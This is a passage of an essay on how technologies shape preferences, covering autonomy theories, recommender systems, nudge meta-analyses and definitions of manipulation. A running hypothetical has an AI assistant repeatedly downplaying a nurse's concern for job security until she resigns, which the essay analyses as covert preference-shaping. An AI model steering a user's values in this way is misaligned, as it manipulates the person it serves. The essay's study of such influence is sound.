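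Crisp challenged Arrington's definition of control by imagining an evil genius who puts electrodes in Crisp's brain and makes him dance a jig by linking the dance to his existing desire for power. Because the genius didn't supply that desire, Arrington's definition implies that the genius doesn't control Crisp, which is hard to believe. Crisp is less convincing when he assumes that people strongly desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge. He suggests that lacking this desire is itself evidence of profound manipulation, which makes it hard to see what could count against his assumption. Timothy Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Manipulation* (2022) takes a position between Arrington's and Crisp's, arguing that even manipulative advertising can be acceptable if people accept, or would accept, the process that changed their desires.

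Arrington and Crisp agree that advertisements can make people want things and that advertising isn't wrong for that reason alone. The notice about the sale and the hidden advertisement for ice cream each produce a new want, but only the shopper who sees the notice gets a chance to judge the product. So even if every technology that widens choice also creates wants, we can still distinguish between the ways it creates them.

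### Learning to enjoy a kind of music

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, threaten the distinction from the other side, since fixed tastes would leave technology nothing to shape. On their theory, people use goods, time and skill to produce the things they ultimately care about, such as the appreciation of music. The amount of appreciation M depends on the time t they spend listening and on their skill S:

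M = M(t, S)

Listening to music makes people better at appreciating it. Each hour of listening then produces more appreciation, so each unit of appreciation takes less time and people consume more of it. Stigler and Becker would explain what looks like a growing taste for music as a fall in the price of appreciation.

Suppose Ruth's choir sings Renaissance polyphony, in which several melodies run at once. In January she finds a recording of it dull and spends her free hour on a film, which is worth 5 to her. In June she chooses the recording. To keep the arithmetic simple, let S be the units of appreciation she gets from an hour of listening and w the value she puts on each unit, so an hour is worth w × S.

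| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Her skill grew | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Her taste changed | 2 × 1 = 2 | 8 × 1 = 8 |

In the top row, w stays at 2 while S rises from 1 to 4 because she has learned to follow the separate voices. In the bottom row, S stays at 1 while w rises from 2 to 8 because she has come to care more about this kind of music. Her choices depend only on w × S, which is the same in both rows, so both explanations predict that she chooses the film in January and the recording in June. They also make the same prediction for every other choice between an hour of polyphony and something else. We therefore couldn't work out which explanation is right from a record of what she listens to, however long.

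A teacher might learn more by testing whether Ruth can pick out the tenor line. If she can't, her skill is less likely to have grown. But if she can, her taste may have changed as well, since some people hear every voice and still find the music dull. Stigler and Becker say their thesis can't be proved directly, and defend it by its predictions. For example, it predicts that young people will spend extra time learning to appreciate music, because they have more years to benefit. But people who expected practice to change their tastes might do the same.

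Their model of harmful addiction shows why we can't judge how much people like something by how much they use it. In the model, taking heroin produces euphoria but makes later doses less effective. If people want euphoria almost as much when it takes more heroin to produce, they take more and more heroin and get less and less euphoria. Ruth, by contrast, listens more because she gets more from each hour. An observer who saw only rising use couldn't tell the two cases apart. So the man with the video feed may be watching for two hours a night because the videos have become either more or less rewarding to him.

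The theory also doesn't make every influence harmless. In Stigler and Becker's account, advertising leads people to believe that a product gives them more of something they already want, such as prestige. That belief may be false, so an advertiser can mislead customers without changing their tastes. Even if Stigler and Becker could explain every preference shift without a change in tastes, we would still need to distinguish giving Ruth a skill from giving her a false belief. The skill widens her choice, as learning to ride does for someone with a bicycle.

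### The fox and the grapes

Lacking an option can also change what people want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to question judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, when a lack of options may already have reduced those wants. If the household in the earlier example gives up on its three unsatisfied wants, it will have everything it wants but be able to do no more than before, so counting satisfied wants is misleading here too.

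Some adjustments to lost options seem sensible. A runner with a ruined knee may take up swimming and stop caring about marathons. She can say why she changed sports and still be glad that she did. By contrast, the fox calls the grapes sour because it can't reach them, and it could hardly go on believing this if it knew why it did. The runner's case fits what Colburn calls character planning, and the fox's fits what Colburn calls an adaptive preference. Colburn says the fox's preference results from covert influence, meaning that the fox can't be aware of what explains it, and thinks such influence undermines autonomy because it makes preferences less of people's own choosing.

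This doesn't mean that every want with an unconscious cause is bad. Few people know where their taste in music came from, but if Ruth learns that she loves polyphony because she joined a choir, she can go on loving it.

The woman with the translation app may have lost interest in the local language in either of these ways. She might say openly that she stopped studying because the app does most of what she needed the language for. Or she might have found the lessons hard and persuaded herself that her neighbours have nothing interesting to say, which is much more like the fox. If the influence was covert, even she couldn't say which had happened. Elster suggested that adaptation, unlike learning, tends to reverse when the options change back. If the fox starts to want the grapes once it has a ladder, it probably never had much evidence that they were sour.

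### Options that nobody can value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't properly value some options until they try them. Someone who has never eaten durian, a pungent tropical fruit, doesn't know how it will taste to them. A larger experience, such as having a first child, may also change what a person cares about. Someone who never much wanted children may become a parent who can't imagine life without them, and it's unclear whether the earlier or the later preferences should guide the decision to have a child.

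One reply is that people can estimate how an experience will turn out. Ruth could ask other singers whether they came to love polyphony and guess that she has a 60% chance of loving it too. Kreps's formula allows for this, since it averages over the ways her tastes might turn out. Paul objects that if people rely entirely on reports from others, they stop choosing by their own sense of what their future would be like. This objection matters little for a fruit or a recording, which Ruth can try. The case of the child is harder, partly because Kreps's formula assumes that a person's choice doesn't affect which tastes they end up with.

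If Paul is right, the fact that someone's earlier self would not have chosen a new want is not enough reason to object to it. In January, Ruth might have turned down the chance to become a lover of polyphony, but she didn't know what it was like to hear the music with a trained ear. The video feed is harder to defend in this way because the man already knew something about the subject he now watches for two hours a night, and it bored him.

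### Two dimensions of one influence

Even if every technology that widened choice also shaped preferences a little, it would not follow that the two effects are the same. A technology might widen choice a lot and shape preferences very little, or the reverse, so it makes sense to ask how much it does of each.

| | Preferences change little | Preferences change a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective options grow** | A late bus takes home someone who already wanted to sing | Choir practice teaches Ruth to love polyphony; the feed gives a man a two-hour habit |
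| **Effective options stay the same or shrink** | The city repaints its buses | An advertising campaign makes people ashamed of last year's coats; a fence keeps the fox from the grapes until it no longer wants them |

A single influence can do several of these things, as the assistant's answer to the nurse might. The two dimensions can also interact, which makes it hard to say how much of a person's benefit comes from each. Suppose that before the man found the feed, he had only a leaflet on plumbing, worth 3 to him then and now. The best video in the catalogue is worth 6 by his old tastes and 9 by his new ones. He seems to have gained 9 − 3 = 6 in total.

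If we value the new options by his old tastes, he gained 6 − 3 = 3 from the options and the other 3 from the change in his tastes. If we use his new tastes, he gained 9 − 3 = 6 from the options and nothing from the change in his tastes, because that change would have made no difference with only the leaflet available. Both calculations are correct, provided that 9 means the same under his new tastes as it would have under his old ones, which is doubtful. Similarly, if both sides of a rectangle grow, there is no single way to say how much of the extra area comes from the length, but we can still measure the length and the width. We can likewise describe which options the man gained and how his preferences changed without dividing his benefit between them.

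It still matters which calculation people use. The makers of the feed would presumably prefer the one based on his new tastes, since they would then get credit for satisfying a want they helped create, which is what Galbraith complained about. But always using people's old tastes would undervalue Ruth's choir, because in January she couldn't appreciate the music properly.

The choir and the feed each gave someone new options and changed what they like, so they belong in the same cell of the table. The size of these effects can't explain why one change seems fine and the other worrying. We also need to know how each change came about and whether the person would approve of it.

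## Whether a changed preference is still the person's own

Ruth would probably be glad that the choir taught her to love polyphony. If so, Arrington would count that love as her own, since he thought a desire is a person's own unless they would rather be without it. Philosophers of autonomy have developed more careful versions of this idea, and several rivals to it. They were thinking more about addicts and brainwashers than about software, but we can turn each theory into a test by working out what someone would have to observe to apply it to a preference shift.

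The example of the man with the video feed already includes such a shift. To add one to the nurse's example, suppose she talks to the assistant several times about leaving her job, and it keeps suggesting that security matters less than she thinks. She comes to care less about security, and she resigns.

### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt built his theory on second-order desires, which are desires about your own desires. He was most interested in second-order volitions, which are wishes for a particular desire to move you to act.

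Frankfurt imagined three drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. One hates the craving and fights it, but always loses. Another is delighted with it and would try to revive it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt thought the willing addict has made his craving his own, even though he couldn't resist it if he tried, while the unwilling addict can truthfully claim that the force moving him is not his own.

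The man with the feed says he enjoys the videos, but that doesn't show which addict he resembles. What he does about the habit is better evidence. If he keeps deleting the app and reinstalling it, he looks unwilling. If his interest flagged and he tried to revive it, he would be willing. He may also never have thought about the habit, which seems quite likely since it grew a few minutes at a time, and then he has neither endorsed nor rejected the preference.

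The wording of the question matters as well. Frankfurt described a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug, so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take it. Similarly, the man might be glad of his new interest and still wish he didn't give in to it every night at midnight. A survey question about only whether he liked having the interest wouldn't reveal that wish.

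Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why second-order desires should have any special authority. They are only more desires, so adding them to a conflict doesn't show which desire is the person's own. If a second-order desire needs the backing of a third-order one, the third needs backing too, and so on without end. Frankfurt had already argued that a decisive commitment to a desire leaves no further question to ask, but Watson thought it arbitrary to stop there. According to Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later admitted that his talk of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". He turned instead to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe as an absence of restlessness or resistance towards one's motives. This stops the regress, but a sufficiently effective feed would leave its viewers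 feeling neither restless nor resistant, so they would meet the test even if the feed had shaped what they want.

Watson instead distinguished what people desire from what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racket, though he sees nothing good about doing so. For Watson, a person's values are roughly the principles and aims that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make for a good life. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that this only moves the regress from desires to values, unless we have reasons to trust the values. Watson's view includes a partial answer, that people can use some of their values to reject others but can't step back from all of them at once. This explains why the questioning has to stop somewhere, but it doesn't show that people stop in the right place.

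To apply Watson's test, we should ask the man at breakfast, as well as at midnight, what he thinks of his habit. Watson warned that a desire can make someone think a thing worthwhile only while they crave it. If the man defends the videos every night but regrets them every morning, he probably doesn't value watching them much.

Both versions of the endorsement test can be too strict. Most people have traits they don't approve of that are still plainly theirs, such as a short temper. Frankfurt later gave an example that counts against Watson in particular. He expected that he would go on loving his children even if he somehow concluded that he ought not to seek their well-being, and he didn't think this would make the love alien to him.

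The tests can also be too lenient, because an influence can produce both a desire and the person's endorsement of it. The philosopher Taylor Cyr describes this as a popular objection to Frankfurt, since brainwashers could give their victim both. Frankfurt accepted something close to this in a footnote, where he supposed that someone had deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, and held that both of them might be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. That may be right about blame, but it doesn't help us decide whether anyone should be allowed to change a person in this way.

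This problem is worse for the nurse than for the man. The feed changed what he wants to watch, but it may not have changed his opinions about sleep and work, which he can use to judge the habit. The assistant changed how much the nurse values security, so even when she calmly consults her values, she finds that they support resigning.

### How the preference arose

If a person's present state of mind can mislead us, we could look at its history instead. John Christman took this approach in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), while granting that nobody is self-made. According to Weimer's *Beyond History* (2009), Christman originally considered a preference autonomous if the person approved of how it developed, or would have approved if they had paid attention, provided that the approval didn't come from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. Christman later revised the condition so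 that the person must not feel alienated from the preference after reflecting at length on how it arose.

An experimenter could try much of this on the man with the feed, because the company presumably keeps a log. He might learn from it that the software first offered him the subject late on a night when he couldn't sleep, and brought it back whenever he seemed about to leave. If he then wants to be rid of the interest, it fails the revised condition. If he says he would have resisted at the time but is glad of the interest now, it passes the revised condition but fails the original one. The nurse could reread her conversations, but she wouldn't learn from them why the assistant kept returning to security.

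In Alfred Mele's best-known example, a philosopher named Ann works twelve hours a day because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about many other things, so their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth the same values as Ann and erase the ones that compete with them. Both women now endorse their work equally. Weimer argues that no theory based only on their present states of mind can distinguish the two cases, although it seems clear that only Ann's values are her own. He thinks Christman's revised condition has trouble here too, because Beth would judge the brainwashing by the values it gave her and might well approve of it.

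The earlier Beth would have objected, so Christman's original condition gives the right answer about her. But it may be wrong about Ruth, who in January might have refused to become a lover of polyphony.

Mele's own proposal does not rely on anyone's approval. He thought a person is compelled to have a value if, among other things, it arose in a way that bypassed their capacities for controlling their mental life, and this left them practically unable to get rid of it. Those capacities include the ability to assess and revise one's principles. Beth's values meet both of these conditions.

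Mele also showed that a good history isn't enough. He imagined Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin so that she can study the experience. Later she judges the experiment too dangerous and finds that she can't stop. Her craving is no longer autonomous, even though she developed it autonomously. So we also need to know whether the man could lose his interest in the videos if he judged it best to. The obvious way to find out is to watch what happens when he resolves to stop at eleven or spends a month without the feed.

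It is harder to observe whether the feed bypassed his judgment. He could have skipped any of the videos, but he never had occasion to consider whether he wanted a two-hour habit. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, note that theories based on a preference's causal history may struggle to draw a non-arbitrary line between influences that defeat autonomy and ordinary ones. Childhood is an especially hard case, since parents pass on many values before their children have much capacity to assess them.

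### Whether reasons could still change it

Another approach is to ask whether a preference would change if good reasons against it appeared. Bernard Berofsky was concerned about states of mind that persist because neither experience nor new information can affect them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, writing mainly about moral responsibility, required that the reasons a person recognises, or would recognise, form a pattern that an outsider could understand and that is at least partly grounded in reality.

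We could test this by changing the person's reasons and seeing whether the preference changes. Suppose the nurse learns that her savings will last two months, not the six she had expected. If she would then postpone resigning, her new attitude to security still responds to her circumstances. If she dismisses that news, then the news that the training grant has closed, and then her sister's experience of doing the same thing, the attitude looks less like a judgment. Dismissing only one of these shows little, because she might have a good reason to.

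Simple tastes need different treatment. No argument could show Ruth that polyphony is dull, but her love of it is still her own. What she does about it should respond to reasons. For example, she should be able to skip a rehearsal when a friend is ill. Similarly, the man may go on finding the videos delightful, as long as he can turn them off when he has to be up at five.

Beth is a problem for this test too. Her implanted love of philosophy could make her very good at noticing reasons, including reasons to change her research topic or take a holiday. Also, even someone who responds perfectly to reasons can respond only to the ones they encounter. If the assistant dwelt on the benefits of leaving and never mentioned the risks, a sensible nurse would be more likely to resign. We would therefore have to ask how the nurse would respond to considerations she hasn't heard, and somebody would have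 to decide which of those are good reasons. Susan Wolf was willing to include such a judgment in her account, since she thought that responsible people must be able to form and revise their values by recognising what is actually true and good.

### What people prefer and how they live

Theories like Wolf's are substantive, meaning they include a claim about what is worth wanting or how a person should regard themselves. In *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, Knutzen (2020) uses Adam and Eve to illustrate two ways of doing this. A direct constraint might be that they are autonomous only if they do not eat the fruit of one particular tree. An indirect constraint would let them choose anything, provided they can appreciate the reasons that bear on the choice. Paul Benson has defended another indirect constraint, that autonomous people must have attitudes such as self-respect.

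Knutzen argues for taking the indirect kind seriously, partly because it seems arbitrary to hold that blindness to facts can undermine autonomy but blindness to values can't. If the nurse resigned because she didn't know the grant had closed, most theorists would see a problem with her autonomy. Knutzen wants them to see a similar problem if she resigned because she couldn't see why anyone should care about having an income.

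Relational theories look at a person's position among other people. Some deny that a person can be autonomous while living under someone else's control, even if they chose that life freely. Under such a theory, we would ask whether the nurse has debts, whether her right to stay in the country depends on her employer, and whether she has anyone to talk to besides the assistant. We would ask whether the man has other company in the evenings and any say over what the feed shows him. These facts are much easier to observe than how someone would react to reasons they have never heard.

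The usual objection is that such theories license paternalism. Autonomy is supposed to protect people from others who would run their lives for their own good. If people count as non-autonomous because of what they want or whom they obey, anyone whose way of life the theorist dislikes loses that protection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the concept would then apply only to lives acceptable from one political or theoretical point of view. For example, a woman who freely enters a convent and vows obedience would fail a strict relational test, though she is clearly autonomous.

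One reply is that the values could be ones all reasonable people accept. Knutzen also suggests that competent adults are owed a strong presumption against interference, which need not be absolute. It also helps to separate the judgment from the remedy. If the man is lonely and the feed exploits this, we could require the company to change the feed, and he would remain free to watch whatever he likes. But relational tests can also count too many preferences as the person's own. Someone with money, friends and a secure job can still pick up a habit they would disown if they saw how it started.

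### Recommenders and self-control

Bonicalzi and colleagues consider recommender systems in terms of both endorsement and responsiveness to reasons. They think a recommendation that suits someone's interests may help them express who they are, and that narrowing an enormous catalogue to a few sensible options may help them choose for good reasons. They see a threat when a system leads people to act on motives they would not have endorsed with enough time and attention, or when it bypasses their reflective thinking altogether.

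Bonicalzi and colleagues also distinguish being autonomous from having a right to others' respect for one's autonomy. Suppose a feed exploits people's fatigue, but one experienced viewer notices and goes to bed. She has lost no autonomy, yet Bonicalzi and colleagues would say the design may still have wronged her by treating her as something to exploit. None of the tests so far would detect this wrong, because they all depend on a change in the person.

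Catena, Tummolini and Santucci (2025), in *Human autonomy with AI in the loop*, use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that autonomy is self-control. They conclude that recommenders can both strengthen and weaken it. By filtering information, recommenders can give people more control over their decisions, but they can also work like a remote control, reducing the ways a person is free to move. The man's feed has arguably done both. It gave him more control over his kitchen by finding a repair video he could not have found alone, but months later it has more influence over his bedtime than he does. So a general verdict on whether recommenders are good for autonomy wouldn't be much use, and we have to judge particular effects on particular people.

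### Asking people how they may be changed

Franklin and colleagues propose that we consider what people themselves think about such influences. They call people's views about the methods of influence "preference-change preferences". Someone who wants to enjoy exercise might welcome encouragement from a friend but object to subliminal messages, even if the messages worked better.

This proposal also raises the question of whether Watson's cool moment is the right time to ask people what they want. Many theorists define a person's ideal preferences as the ones they would have with full information, plenty of time and no pressure. But Franklin and colleagues point out that trusting one's calm self is already a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge when they are emotional. If so, we would also have to ask people whether to rely on the preferences they have when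 calm or when emotional.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that a person can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, as with a guilty pleasure, or wish for a taste they lack. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that learned this dislike and hid every mushroom recipe would help to trap its user in an unwanted preference. Ashton and Franklin conclude that tracing what caused a change in preference is not enough to tell whether the change is welcome.

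They suggest that a recommender able to predict how an item would change someone should get that person's consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that someone listed as loving 1970s musicals could explain that they only watched them on one unusual weekend.

An advantage of this approach is that the same influence can be acceptable for one person and not for another. The assistant's remarks about security were what the nurse asked for if she told it at the start to challenge her priorities, but not if she asked only for facts and help with her budget. The other tests have no obvious way to take such a request into account.

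Asking would be difficult in practice. No single video gave the man his habit, so if the company had asked for his consent before each one, he would probably have agreed every time. A better question would tell him where his habit was likely to lead, for example that people who watch as he does often reach two hours a night. That requires predictions that may be wrong. His answer could also depend on how the company worded the question.

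A more basic problem is that an influence can change meta-preferences too. Ashton and Franklin expect these to be more stable than ordinary preferences. Seeing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it won't remove their wish to be healthy. But they concede that a recommender could target people's meta-preferences so that people would approve of its other effects on what they want, and they don't know how easy this would be.

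Suppose that in January the man would have allowed the feed to introduce him to new subjects but not to keep him up at night. Over the year, it also shows him many cheerful videos about people who gave up planning their evenings and let their apps surprise them. When the company asks him in December, he says the feed may change him however it likes. Judged by his December answer, everything the feed has done is acceptable. If we ask whether he accepts the way his meta-preferences changed, he will probably say yes to that too, and we are back in the regress Watson described.

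His January answer shouldn't bind him just because it is earlier. Suppose a woman's family distrusted novels, and at eighteen she would have refused to let fiction influence her. At thirty, after years of reading and arguing with friends, she welcomes that influence. Her family and her friends both shaped her meta-preferences, and it would be absurd to hold her to the earlier one because it came first.

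Her permission and his seem to differ in how they arose and whether they are still open to challenge. She heard from people on several sides, while he got his new attitude from the system that benefits from it. We could explain to him how the feed chose those cheerful videos, switch it off for a month, and have someone with no stake in the answer ask him again. If he withdraws his permission, the company should not rely on what he said in December. If he stands by it, that is some evidence the attitude is his own, though a month may not be long enough to undo the effects of a year.

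Asking Beth whether she approves of her new values wouldn't help, because her brainwashers removed any values she could have used to object. Recommenders and assistants don't change people so thoroughly. They usually change a few preferences and leave many others by which the person can judge the result, so the person's approval is normally some evidence that a changed preference is still their own. Approval is weaker evidence when an influence has changed the values the person would use to judge it, and then we have to look more closely at what the influencer did.

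## Nudges, defaults and manipulation

Some influences change what a person does without removing any options. When the events page on Ruth's phone listed the choir above the films, she could still watch any film she liked, but the new order might have got her out of the house. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made such influences famous in *Nudge* (2008). They defined a nudge as a feature of the choice architecture (the way options are presented) that predictably changes behaviour without ruling out any option or greatly altering prices or other economic incentives. Moving fruit to eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning or taxing cake is not.

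Thaler and Sunstein wanted employers and governments to use nudges that make people better off "as judged by themselves". Without that condition, a cafeteria manager who cared only about health could steer everyone towards salad, including people who know the risks of eating cake and still prefer it.

### Better off by whose judgment

This standard is easy to apply to someone with a settled view. If a worker has meant for years to join the pension plan but has never filled in the form, automatic enrolment gives her what she already wanted. The standard is harder to apply when the nudge changes the person's judgment. Suppose the page lists the choir first, Ruth goes, and by spring she loves polyphony and is glad of the nudge. If the page had kept the films at the top, she might have become a keen filmgoer and been glad of that. Each design makes her better off by the judgment it helped to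 produce, so the page's designers can't use the standard to choose between them.

Sunstein acknowledged this in a 2018 paper. He thought the standard worked when people had clear preferences beforehand or wanted help with self-control, but gave no single answer when they would be content with whatever the nudge led to. He suggested that designers could then study people's welfare directly, or find out what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. The first method leaves the judgment to whoever defines welfare, while the second leaves it to people in Ruth's position, though she may differ from most of them. In reply, Robert Sugden raised the more general doubt that people often have no settled preferences beneath their mistakes for a nudge to serve.

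The standard therefore works best for nudges that change what people choose without changing what they prefer. We need to look at the experiments to find out which nudges do this.

### Pension savers

Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published the classic study of pension defaults in 2001. Workers at a large American company used to have to sign up for its retirement plan. In April 1998 the company began enrolling new workers automatically, at 3% of their pay, unless they opted out. The following year, 86% of the workers hired under the new rule were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it. The comparison was not randomized, but the earlier group had had more time to join, which makes the gap more impressive.

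Automatic enrollment clearly changed what people did, but it probably didn't make them care more about their old age. Most of those enrolled automatically stayed at exactly 3%, a rate few workers had picked when they chose for themselves. If the rule had made them want to save more, many would have raised the rate, but they seem simply not to have done the paperwork to change it.

We also learn little about preferences from such workers staying in the plan for years, since anyone who does nothing stays in. Even if the company went back to the old rule for new workers, those already enrolled would remain. Under a default, we learn what people prefer only when they have to choose again, for example when they move to an employer that gives them a blank form. James Choi and colleagues (2024) followed savings in nine American plans over a longer period and found that many workers withdrew their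 money when they changed jobs. Over the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by only about 0.6% of income. A default can strongly influence one decision and have much less effect on later ones.

### Nudges in general

In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from 212 publications on nudges, including defaults, labels and reminders. They found an average effect of d = 0.43, which means the nudged and un-nudged groups differed by 0.43 standard deviations, a measure of how much people vary. If the results follow a bell curve, the average nudged person is ahead of about 67% of the un-nudged group.

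This average would be too high if researchers tended to publish successful trials and leave the others unpublished, a problem called publication bias. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same results with models that estimate how likely each kind of result is to be published. The average fell to 0.04, which would put the average nudged person ahead of only about 52% of people who weren't nudged. For nudges that work by giving information, the data were about 34 times more likely if the average effect was zero than if it wasn't. For nudges that change the structure of a decision, including defaults, the corrected average was 0.12 and the evidence was inconclusive. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also disputed the original conclusion in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

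*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) challenges an assumption behind these corrections, that the true effects of different nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, nearly half of all nudges must backfire. But 91% of the estimates are positive, so the models imply that researchers left many backfiring nudges unpublished. The same data would fit if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired. Maier and colleagues themselves noted that some nudges might work even if the average effect is zero.

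Probably no one needs the average. The largest effect in the collection, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria whose customers ate more on days with bigger portions. Replication Index attributes the size of that figure to the way the researchers measured eating. Everyone who cleared their plate got the same maximum score, which left very little variation to divide the difference by. The effect on calories in the whole meal was about 0.80. It is also debatable whether a bigger portion is a nudge. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) argue that averaging such different results produces a meaningless number, even if it is corrected.

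In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected every trial run by two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States, 126 trials with 23 million people, so they didn't have to guess how many failures were missing. The average nudge raised take-up of whatever it promoted by 1.4 percentage points in these trials, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the difference. At the nudge units' average, if a government sends 1,000 people a better letter, about 14 more of them will do what it asks, not 87. That can still be well worth having, since a better letter costs almost nothing.

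Later syntheses have not settled the dispute. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that Hu and colleagues (2025) pooled fourteen meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and found an average effect of 0.27. The average stayed about the same under one correction for publication bias, but fell to 0.004 under another that allows for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) included financial incentives and training as well as nudges. It found an average effect of 0.173 before correction and 0.063 after, with large unexplained differences between interventions.

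All these figures measure behaviour, such as signing up, paying or eating, so even an effect of 0.43 would not show that anyone's preferences had changed.

### Taking the nudge away

Home energy reports are letters that tell households how their energy use compares with their neighbours'. They are one of the few nudges whose effects researchers have followed after the nudge stopped. Hunt Allcott and Todd Rogers found that the savings shrink by 10 to 20% a year once the letters stop. Some of the remaining savings may come from habit, as *Emotion Beyond Bias* suggests, and some may come from a new fridge or better insulation. A household that bought an efficient fridge would go on saving energy even if it stopped caring about energy. To show that preferences had shifted, researchers would have to find the same households also making more effort to save energy in new situations, such as on holiday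 or after moving house.

*Emotion Beyond Bias* also describes a 2022 review by Denise de Ridder, Floor Kroese and Laurens van Gestel of what makes people susceptible to nudges. They found that it depended on whether people already wanted the option the nudge favoured. It made no difference whether people were thinking carefully or deciding automatically, or whether anyone had told them about the nudge. This suggests that a nudge such as rearranging a cafeteria is unlikely to change people's values.

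Other kinds of steering may be stronger than nudges. A nudge unit sends everyone the same letter, so its results are a poor guide to what a video feed tailored to each viewer can do.

### Training people instead

Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff contrast nudges with boosts, which are meant to improve people's own decision-making skills. One well-known boost teaches people to turn percentages into counts. Suppose 1% of women at a screening have breast cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy women also test positive, so only 9 of the 98 women with positive results, or about 9%, have cancer. Given only the percentages, many people, doctors included, conclude that a woman with a positive result very probably has cancer. Someone who learns to use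 counts can apply the method to any other test, whoever presents the figures.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest telling nudges and boosts apart by what happens when the intervention ends. If people go back to what they did before, it was probably a nudge, and if the change lasts, it was probably a boost. But a change can also last because people have formed a habit, or because the intervention has changed what they want. A better test is whether people can apply what they learned to a new problem, and whether they can use it to reach conclusions the trainer wouldn't like. The man with the video feed might learn to turn off automatic playback and move the app off his home screen. He could use the same methods on a shopping app, or decide that he likes the feed as it is.

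Boosts widen effective options, as Ruth's lessons in following the tenor line do, but they require more effort from people. A worker has to give up an afternoon for a course on pensions, and those who need it most may not come, whereas a default works even on people who never open a letter about their pension. A lesson also does little for someone who knows how to save but keeps putting it off.

### Three definitions of manipulation

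A nudge can be weak and still be manipulative, so we can't judge whether nudging is acceptable from effect sizes alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most philosophers who define manipulation see it as trickery, pressure or bypassing reason.

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits the cinema that supposedly sold ice cream with subliminal advertisements. Taken literally, though, it leaves out almost everything people ordinarily call manipulation, because someone who gives in to nagging or flattery has usually thought about it. If we stretch the idea to include any influence that works by something other than reasons, it covers too much. A good suit at an interview gives the employer hardly any evidence of what the candidate is like on other days, but few people would call wearing one manipulation.

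Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more precisely as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". Their definition explains why people find online influence so disturbing, since they rarely know what a company has inferred about them or how it uses the information.

But people can manipulate each other openly. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels, even though she can see exactly what he is doing. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, whether a car salesman manipulated a customer would depend on how alert the customer was, and governments might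 conclude that they should train customers instead of restraining salesmen. Defenders of the view that manipulation must be hidden could reply that a salesman whose trick the customer spots has tried to manipulate and failed, but that reply doesn't explain Janice's case, because her father succeeded.

Robert Noggle's early theory treats manipulation as a kind of trickery that includes more than lying. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the manipulator thinks they should meet. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs and also a jealousy that Iago knows is unwarranted. The theory also covers many guilt trips, provided the person inducing the guilt thinks it is excessive. It doesn't cover the guilt trip by Janice's father, because he believes she ought to feel guilty.

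Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a case of manipulation without trickery. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. If he means it, her belief is true and her alarm is appropriate, so he hasn't tricked her. Noggle has since proposed that manipulators get people to make mistakes, and that pressure does this by making them act against their own better judgment. But Carola may correctly judge that a bad lunch is better than an injured husband, in which case Mark has manipulated her without getting her to make a mistake.

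Cases like Carola's suggest that manipulation is pressure that falls short of force. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he should take the drug, but does so to stay on good terms. But Iago manipulates Othello without putting any pressure on him, by planting a handkerchief for him to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation.

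Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers the examples better, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common or why we use one word for both. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no strict definition, and that influences can only resemble its clearest cases more or less closely.

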